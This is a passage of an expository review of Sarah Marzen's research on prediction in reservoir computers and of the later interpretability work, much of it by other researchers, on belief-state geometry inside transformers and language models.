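where p(σ) is how often the process is in causal state σ, and max p(x|σ) is the probability of the likeliest symbol from there. In the 0-1-random process, two of the three states allow no errors and the third allows an error half the time, which gives 1/6.

Marzen and colleagues built large ε-machines by starting with up to 3,000 states, choosing each transition's destination and the symbol probabilities at random, and removing the roughly 20% of states that the process would never revisit. For these processes, the lowest possible error rate, P_min, is about 1/4. Random guessing is wrong about half the time, so scores should fall between 50% and 75% correct.

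Their main target was the "next-generation" reservoir computer, a recent design that stores only the last m inputs and relies on a more elaborate output layer. If those m inputs leave a predictor uncertain about the next symbol, no output layer can help. Fano's inequality turns that uncertainty into a minimum error rate P:

H[next symbol | last m symbols] ≤ −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P).

An observer who knows the causal state of one of these random processes faces about 0.72 bits of uncertainty per symbol, and an observer with no memory faces a full bit. After 15 symbols, the uncertainty was still roughly 0.3 bits above the minimum, so a window of that length had helped very little. Marzen and colleagues found that for reasonably long windows the error rate must be at least about 60% above the minimum, which means being wrong about 40% of the time instead of 25%.

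They then trained four kinds of network on 100 random processes, each built from 300 starting states. Two were ordinary reservoir computers, one with a simple output layer and one whose output layer also used products of pairs of nodes. The others were a next-generation reservoir with a window of ten symbols and an LSTM. To keep the comparison fair, each network passed about the same number of values to its output layer, 110 for the LSTM. The LSTM did best, and the next-generation design was the best of the reservoirs. All four had error rates at least about 50% above the lowest possible rate, so they were right at most about 62% of the time, roughly halfway between chance and the best possible score.

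The gap can be much larger for a process in which the intervals between events are occasionally extremely long. In one such test, an ideal predictor errs once in 10,000 symbols, while one with a short window errs at least 200 times as often. Marzen and colleagues put the increase at 10⁵% in their introduction and 10⁴% in their results, but the error rates imply about 2 × 10⁴%. The ratio is large mainly because the minimum is so small, since 200 times the minimum is still an error rate of only 2%. For another process, in which the information shared by past and future grows with the logarithm of their length, a window would need more than 1,000 symbols to bring the bound within 10% of the minimum.

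Marzen and colleagues acknowledge that large random ε-machines do not resemble real-world signals, and that poor scores on them may not be surprising. They reply that a network with N nodes need not use them to store the last N symbols, but could store N features that reach much further back. They also argue that any real signal has an ε-machine, so researchers could build more realistic tests in the same way. Both replies are reasonable, but neither supports the paper's opening, where they mention GPT-4 and then deny that predicting sequences is nearly a solved problem. The experiments used tiny networks and no transformer. The ideal predictor also starts with perfect knowledge of the process, whereas the networks had to learn it from examples. The bound on short windows is more secure, because it holds however much a network is trained.

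### Reservoirs with time delays

Marzen and colleagues concluded that researchers should work on improving reservoirs with longer memories. One way to lengthen memory is a time delay, which makes a reservoir's state depend on what the state was some time ago. Marzen had written about the idea for *Physics Magazine*, after S. Kamyar Tavakoli and André Longtin of the University of Ottawa found that delays improved both memory and prediction. Mullarkey and Marzen (2025), in *New analytic formulae for memory and prediction functions in reservoir computers*, worked out the linear case exactly. Their reservoir follows

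ds/dt = Σ Kⱼ s(t − Tⱼ) + v x(t),

where x is the input, s is the reservoir's state, and each Kⱼ is the strength of the feedback that arrives after a delay Tⱼ.

The score m(τ) is the squared correlation from Marzen's 2017 paper, here between the reservoir's present state and the input a time τ later (or earlier, if τ is negative). The usual way to find it is to simulate the reservoir. Mullarkey and Marzen instead treat the reservoir as a filter, which passes some frequencies in the input more strongly than others. For a reservoir with a single state variable, this gives

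m(τ) = [∫ e^(−iωτ) P(ω) H(ω) dω]² / [∫ P(ω) |H(ω)|² dω · ∫ P(ω) dω],

where P(ω) is the strength of frequency ω in the input and H(ω) = v / (iω − Σ Kⱼ e^(−iωTⱼ)) describes how the reservoir responds to it. The delays appear only in H, where they add ripples to a filter that otherwise just favours low frequencies.

The formula matched a simulation in which the input was the position of a weight on a spring, pushed by noise. It also worked well for a slightly nonlinear reservoir. It did badly when Mullarkey and Marzen had to estimate P(ω) from data, sometimes giving negative values, which are impossible for a squared correlation.

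In their example, one delay improved memory and prediction, and three delays improved them a little more. But in the equations, each delay adds another feedback term and another copy of the input, apparently at the same strength, so some of the gain may come from a stronger response to the input. Mullarkey and Marzen do not propose linear reservoirs as practical predictors, because the Wiener filter already sets the limit on how well these can predict. They hope the formula will help explain which delays and connections suit a given input, and that the lessons will carry over to nonlinear reservoirs.

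### The Santa Fe workshop and the astrocyte project

In July 2023 Marzen and Crutchfield brought neuroscientists, physicists, computer scientists and others to the Santa Fe Institute for a five-day workshop, "Sensory Prediction: Engineered and Evolved". The National Science Foundation, the institute and the Keck department provided about $75,000. Marzen said the goal was a unifying framework for sensory prediction, with a measure of efficient prediction and a theory of how organisms achieve it. Crutchfield said the questions came largely from the physical sciences but could bring new insights to biology and neuroscience.

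Marzen's largest project so far also borrows from biology. The U.S. Army Research Office is providing $7.5 million over five years for research on astrocytes, star-shaped brain cells that AI researchers have mostly ignored. According to Maryland Today's *Inspired by Brain's Hidden Half, UMD-led Project Aims for Smarter AI*, the physicist Wolfgang Losert and three colleagues at the University of Maryland lead the project with Marzen. They plan to study what astrocytes contribute to computation in the brain and whether similar mechanisms can help AI learn faster and cope better when conditions change.

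The results reported so far come from earlier work in Losert's group. One study combined fast artificial neurons with artificial astrocytes that respond over longer periods, and the networks that learned fastest had about twice as many astrocytes as neurons. The University of Maryland's *UMD Leads MURI to Build Smarter Artificial Intelligence* compares this to the ratio in the human brain, but it also puts neurons at about half of all brain cells, in which case astrocytes could not outnumber them two to one. Another study made the connections in a network strengthen and weaken rhythmically. The resulting algorithm detected trouble earlier than existing tools in simulated data from failing jet engines and from a water treatment plant under cyberattack. Neither study shows what the new project will achieve, and the accounts do not credit Marzen with either.

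Pintor reports Marzen's comments in *Scripps Physicist Helps Research Team Win Major Federal Grant Advancing Energy-Efficient AI*, an article on what seems to be the same project. Pintor describes a planned system that would combine living and artificial neural networks. It is meant to use much less energy than current AI, though none of these accounts includes a measurement of the savings. Marzen contributes her knowledge of how patterns of connection give neural systems particular functions, a question she had studied in randomly wired sensors at MIT. She said that she takes concerns about AI's risks seriously, and that researchers should set guardrails and keep what they build limited, transparent and good for society. She thinks that reducing AI's environmental footprint while being deliberate about its capabilities would be a meaningful step forward.

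## Work on the internal states of transformers, 2023–2026

Marzen came to work on transformers through a message from Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who was then studying prediction in the visual cortex of rats. Shai had come across computational mechanics years earlier but had never found a use for it in his field. When ChatGPT appeared, its abilities contradicted most of what he believed about how brains produce intelligent behaviour. Shai and Paul Riechers, a physicist from Crutchfield's group and a co-author of Marzen's benchmark paper, told Daniel Filan the story in September 2024 in the AI safety podcast episode *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*.

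Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a researcher at University College London, was the link between Shai and Riechers. He had met Shai at an event and talked with him about applying computational mechanics to neural networks. He later wrote to Riechers, unprompted, that the theory was the answer to AI safety. Riechers thought he sounded crazy. Riechers and Shai both objected that the theory describes a state that changes as each symbol arrives, while a transformer has no such state to carry forward. Gietelink Oldenziel eventually persuaded Riechers that it was worth studying how a transformer's activity changes from one position in the text to the next.

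Shai messaged Marzen after a frustrating day with the rats, and he remembers their meeting as "really great". The four then began to meet, probably in the second half of 2023. Shai and colleagues posted their first results on LessWrong in April 2024 and a full paper in May. The paper's fifth author was Lucas Teixeira of PIBBSS, an AI safety organisation that supported the work. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for its 2024 proceedings.

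### Looking for belief states

A transformer is trained only on the symbols, without any information about the hidden states. The team wanted to know whether it would still learn to represent belief states.

They trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3, the three-state process from Marzen and Crutchfield's 2017 paper. The network had four layers and took up to ten symbols as input. At each position in a sequence, a transformer has a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In this network the list had 64 numbers.

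Because the team knew the HMM, they could calculate the correct belief state for every possible sequence. They recorded the residual stream for the same sequences and looked for one linear formula to convert it into the belief state:

b ≈ W a + c,

where a is the 64 numbers, b is the three probabilities, and W and c are constants. Ordinary linear regression chose the constants that made the squared error smallest across all the sequences.

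When the team plotted the converted activity from the final layer, they got a close copy of the Mess3 fractal. A formula with this many adjustable constants might produce a similar picture from almost any data, so they ran several checks. The fractal was absent early in training and sharpened as the network's predictions improved. A formula fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states so that each sequence was paired with the wrong one, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle.

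These checks show that the match is real, but tests on Mess3 cannot show that the network represents anything beyond its prediction of the next symbol. At the team's settings, the probability that the next symbol is A is about 0.11 plus 0.66 times the probability of state A, and the same formula applies to B and C. A plot of perfect next-symbol predictions would therefore be the same fractal at about two-thirds the size.

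Shai and colleagues dealt with this by training a second transformer on the random-random-XOR process, which emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. The process has 36 belief states. As in the 0-1-random process, many of them give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later symbols.

The team compared the theoretical distance between each pair of belief states with the distance between their representations in the transformer. The two sets of distances agreed closely, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. Distances between next-symbol predictions matched the transformer's distances much less well, with an R² of 0.31. So the transformer kept distinctions that it did not need to predict the next symbol. Shai later reviewed the April post, which covers only Mess3, and wrote that he should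 have included this experiment.

The regression fit well only when the team combined the residual streams of all the layers, which also gave it more inputs. Shai told Filan that the theory explains why the final layer is not enough on its own. Its contents go straight into the next-symbol prediction and can no longer reach other positions, so distinctions that don't affect that prediction would be useless there. Riechers added that he did not understand why the network drops those distinctions, since it could just as well keep them.

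### What the paper takes from Marzen's earlier work

The paper does not list each author's contributions, but it draws on Marzen's earlier research. Shai and colleagues take Mess3 from the 2017 paper and also cite it for a version of rate-distortion theory that they expect could predict how the geometry changes during training. When Filan asked how much worse predictions would get if a network had only a blurred copy of the fractal, Shai pointed to Marzen's mathematical work on that question.

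Shai and colleagues also cite Crutchfield and Marzen's 2015 paper on nonergodic processes, such as the coin of unknown bias. Similarly, a language model has to infer from the conversation what kind of user is writing while also tracking where that user's text is heading. Shai and colleagues suggest that the theory could predict how quickly a model adapts to a new user, but they tested only ergodic processes.

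### Objections

It isn't obvious that a transformer needs belief states. Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield published a result in 2001 showing that recurrent networks do. Like Marzen and Crutchfield's bacteria, a recurrent network has no access to a record of the past, whereas a transformer can access the earlier symbols and compute what it needs each time. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the 2001 result does not apply directly to transformers, and they present belief states in transformers as a hypothesis that their experiments support.

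*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) includes a proof that a next-token predictor need not have a belief state at the point where it produces its output. This agrees with what the team saw in the final layer of the XOR network, but the proof does not cover earlier layers.

A belief state could also be present in a form that a linear formula cannot recover. At a hackathon in June 2024, Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the XOR task perfectly, and its belief states were not linearly represented. Shai and colleagues reply that this makes their finding more informative, because training produced a linear solution when others were available, but they have no explanation for why. At the same event, Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks, so it does not seem to depend on the transformer design.

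Two other limits were more serious for applying the work to language models. The 2024 paper did not test whether the networks used the belief states that could be read from them, and reading a belief state from a network does not show that the network uses it. The experiments were also tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, whereas a language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The belief states for ordinary text would need far more dimensions than any residual stream has, so a language model could represent them only in compressed form.

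### How attention builds the fractal

Much of the follow-up work has come from Simplex, a research organisation that Shai and Riechers founded in 2024. It had about ten people by the time of Shai's review, around 600 days after the April post. Marzen did not co-author any of the follow-up studies described below.

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) asked how a transformer can arrive at belief states. Beliefs are updated one step at a time, but attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier positions, handles all of those positions at once and can only add up a separate contribution from each.

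They worked out the best that such a sum can do. Start with the belief before any symbols arrive, then add, for each symbol, the change it would cause if it were the only one seen:

belief ≈ π + Σ [Pr(state now | symbol at position s) − π],

where π is the starting belief, 1/3 for each state of Mess3. Older symbols matter less, because the process may have switched states since. For Mess3 their effect shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x per step, where x is the chance of moving to each of the other states. With x = 0.15, a symbol has 55% of its original effect after one step and 30% after two.

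In one-layer transformers trained on Mess3, the attention weights fell off at almost exactly this rate. The activity just after attention closely matched the sum and formed a fractal different from that of the belief states. The rest of the layer then transformed it into the correct shape. Some correction is necessary because the sum treats each symbol as independent evidence and can overshoot. At the settings of the 2024 experiment, ten As in a row would give state A a "probability" above 1.

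The theory also predicted that transformers with a single attention head would do worse when x is greater than 1/3. In that case, the process is less likely to stay in a state than to move to either of the others, so evidence for state A now is evidence against it one step later. The weights should then alternate between positive and negative, but attention weights are never negative. Single-head transformers did perform worse on these processes, and a second head restored their performance, with one head supplying the positive terms and the other the negative ones.

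The match was best when symbols were only moderately reliable, with α (the chance that a symbol matches the new state) between 0.2 and 0.6. It got gradually worse outside that range, including at 0.85, the value used in the original experiment. Mess3 is also unusually simple because the attention weights depend almost entirely on how far back a symbol is, while in ordinary text they also depend on what the words are.

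### Fitting more beliefs into less space

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) addresses the size of the representation needed when data come from several independent processes running side by side. An observer could keep one probability for every combination of the processes' hidden states, or a separate belief about each process. With five processes of three states each, the first approach takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the second takes 5 × 2 = 10.

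The team merged the outputs of five such processes into single tokens, with 432 possible values, so that nothing in the data showed there were five. Three of the processes were versions of Mess3. The other two also had three-dimensional belief spaces but were not ordinary HMMs. By the end of training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activity. Tracking every combination would have taken 135 dimensions by the same measure. Larger networks with room to track every combination gave similar results.

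When the team made the processes depend on each other in ways that separate beliefs cannot capture, the transformers still began with separate beliefs and added dimensions only later in training. Keeping separate beliefs is a plausible way for a model to compress its beliefs about text if text divides into nearly independent parts, but the experiment does not show that text divides this way. The experiment also has the same weakness as Mess3, because in each process the belief corresponds exactly to a next-symbol prediction.

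In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended this to two agents that respond to each other's outputs. They proved that an observer's beliefs about the agents stay separate if they start separate, even though the agents keep influencing each other. A transformer trained on the joint sequence represented the beliefs about each agent in separate parts of the residual stream, and a linear formula recovered both with an R² of at least 0.992.

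They also tested whether the network uses these beliefs to make predictions. They replaced its belief about one agent with the belief a different sequence would have produced, then checked whether the next prediction changed to match. The replacement moved the prediction about 98% of the way from no effect to the best result expected of the network. This provided the causal evidence the 2024 paper lacked, although the method did not work on every process they tried.

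### Tests on language models

All of these networks were trained on the process they were later tested on. Language models are not, but they can pick up a pattern from a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models, the largest with about nine billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 different HMMs. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

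After that point, a linear formula could recover the belief states from the models' activity. The best R² for each combination of model and HMM was between 0.83 and 0.99. Since Mess3 cannot separate beliefs from next-symbol predictions, the team designed three new families of HMMs that can. For two of them, the activity gave a better estimate of the belief state than perfect next-symbol probabilities would. Results for the third were mixed.

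The high scores overstate how well the models track the process. Sequences in which each letter depended on at most the previous one also produced fairly high scores for most families. Balcells and colleagues examined Qwen3.5-9B most closely, and its predictions were typically only as good as those of a predictor that uses the last three to five letters. Some of the information in its activity apparently did not reach its output.

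Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief state inside the models. The next prediction then matched the new belief about as well as an unmodified model's prediction matches the true one. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. But every belief state implies a next-symbol prediction, so the replacement may have worked only by changing the information about the next symbol. Whether the rest of the belief state affects later predictions is unresolved.

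In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used ordinary-looking text instead of strings of random letters. Jerpelea had a language model write the text while secretly pushing it toward one of eight unrelated features arranged in a ring. At each token, the active feature had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text and compared its activity with the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up.

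The R² was 0.49. A transformer trained on text in which the feature could jump to any of the other seven, with no ring to learn, scored 0.41 on the same test. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising which feature is active, and only the remaining 0.08 suggests that the network learned how the features follow one another. Jerpelea's reading is supported by the fact that this difference disappeared in stretches before the first change of feature, where knowing the ring doesn't help.

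With real text, nobody knows the hidden states in advance. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose combined activity forms a triangle or a similar shape, as beliefs about a few hidden states would. Levinson found 13 candidates and tested whether the position inside the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five candidates passed at least one of two versions of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups passed either version.

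The most promising candidate seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. It was the only one that passed a version of the prediction test and changed the model's writing in the expected direction when Levinson altered it. But random groups also scored well on that kind of intervention, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

### Views on AI safety

Shai and Riechers see this research as a contribution to AI safety. Shai told Filan that researchers lack test cases in which they know the correct internal features, so they cannot tell how well their tools for finding features work. Small networks with known belief states could supply such cases. Riechers hopes that a better understanding of AI will lead to better decisions, even if it shows that things are likely to go badly. He told Mahalingam (2025) that experts who disagree about whether advanced AI will end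 in extinction or flourishing often talk past each other. He wants to give them a shared scientific basis for the argument. The interview appears in *Understanding intelligence*, published by the Astera Institute, which funds Simplex.

Marzen did not take part in either interview. Her only known public comments on AI risk were about the astrocyte project. She does not appear to have said whether computational mechanics can make AI safer, or to have published more on the internal workings of transformers since the 2024 paper.
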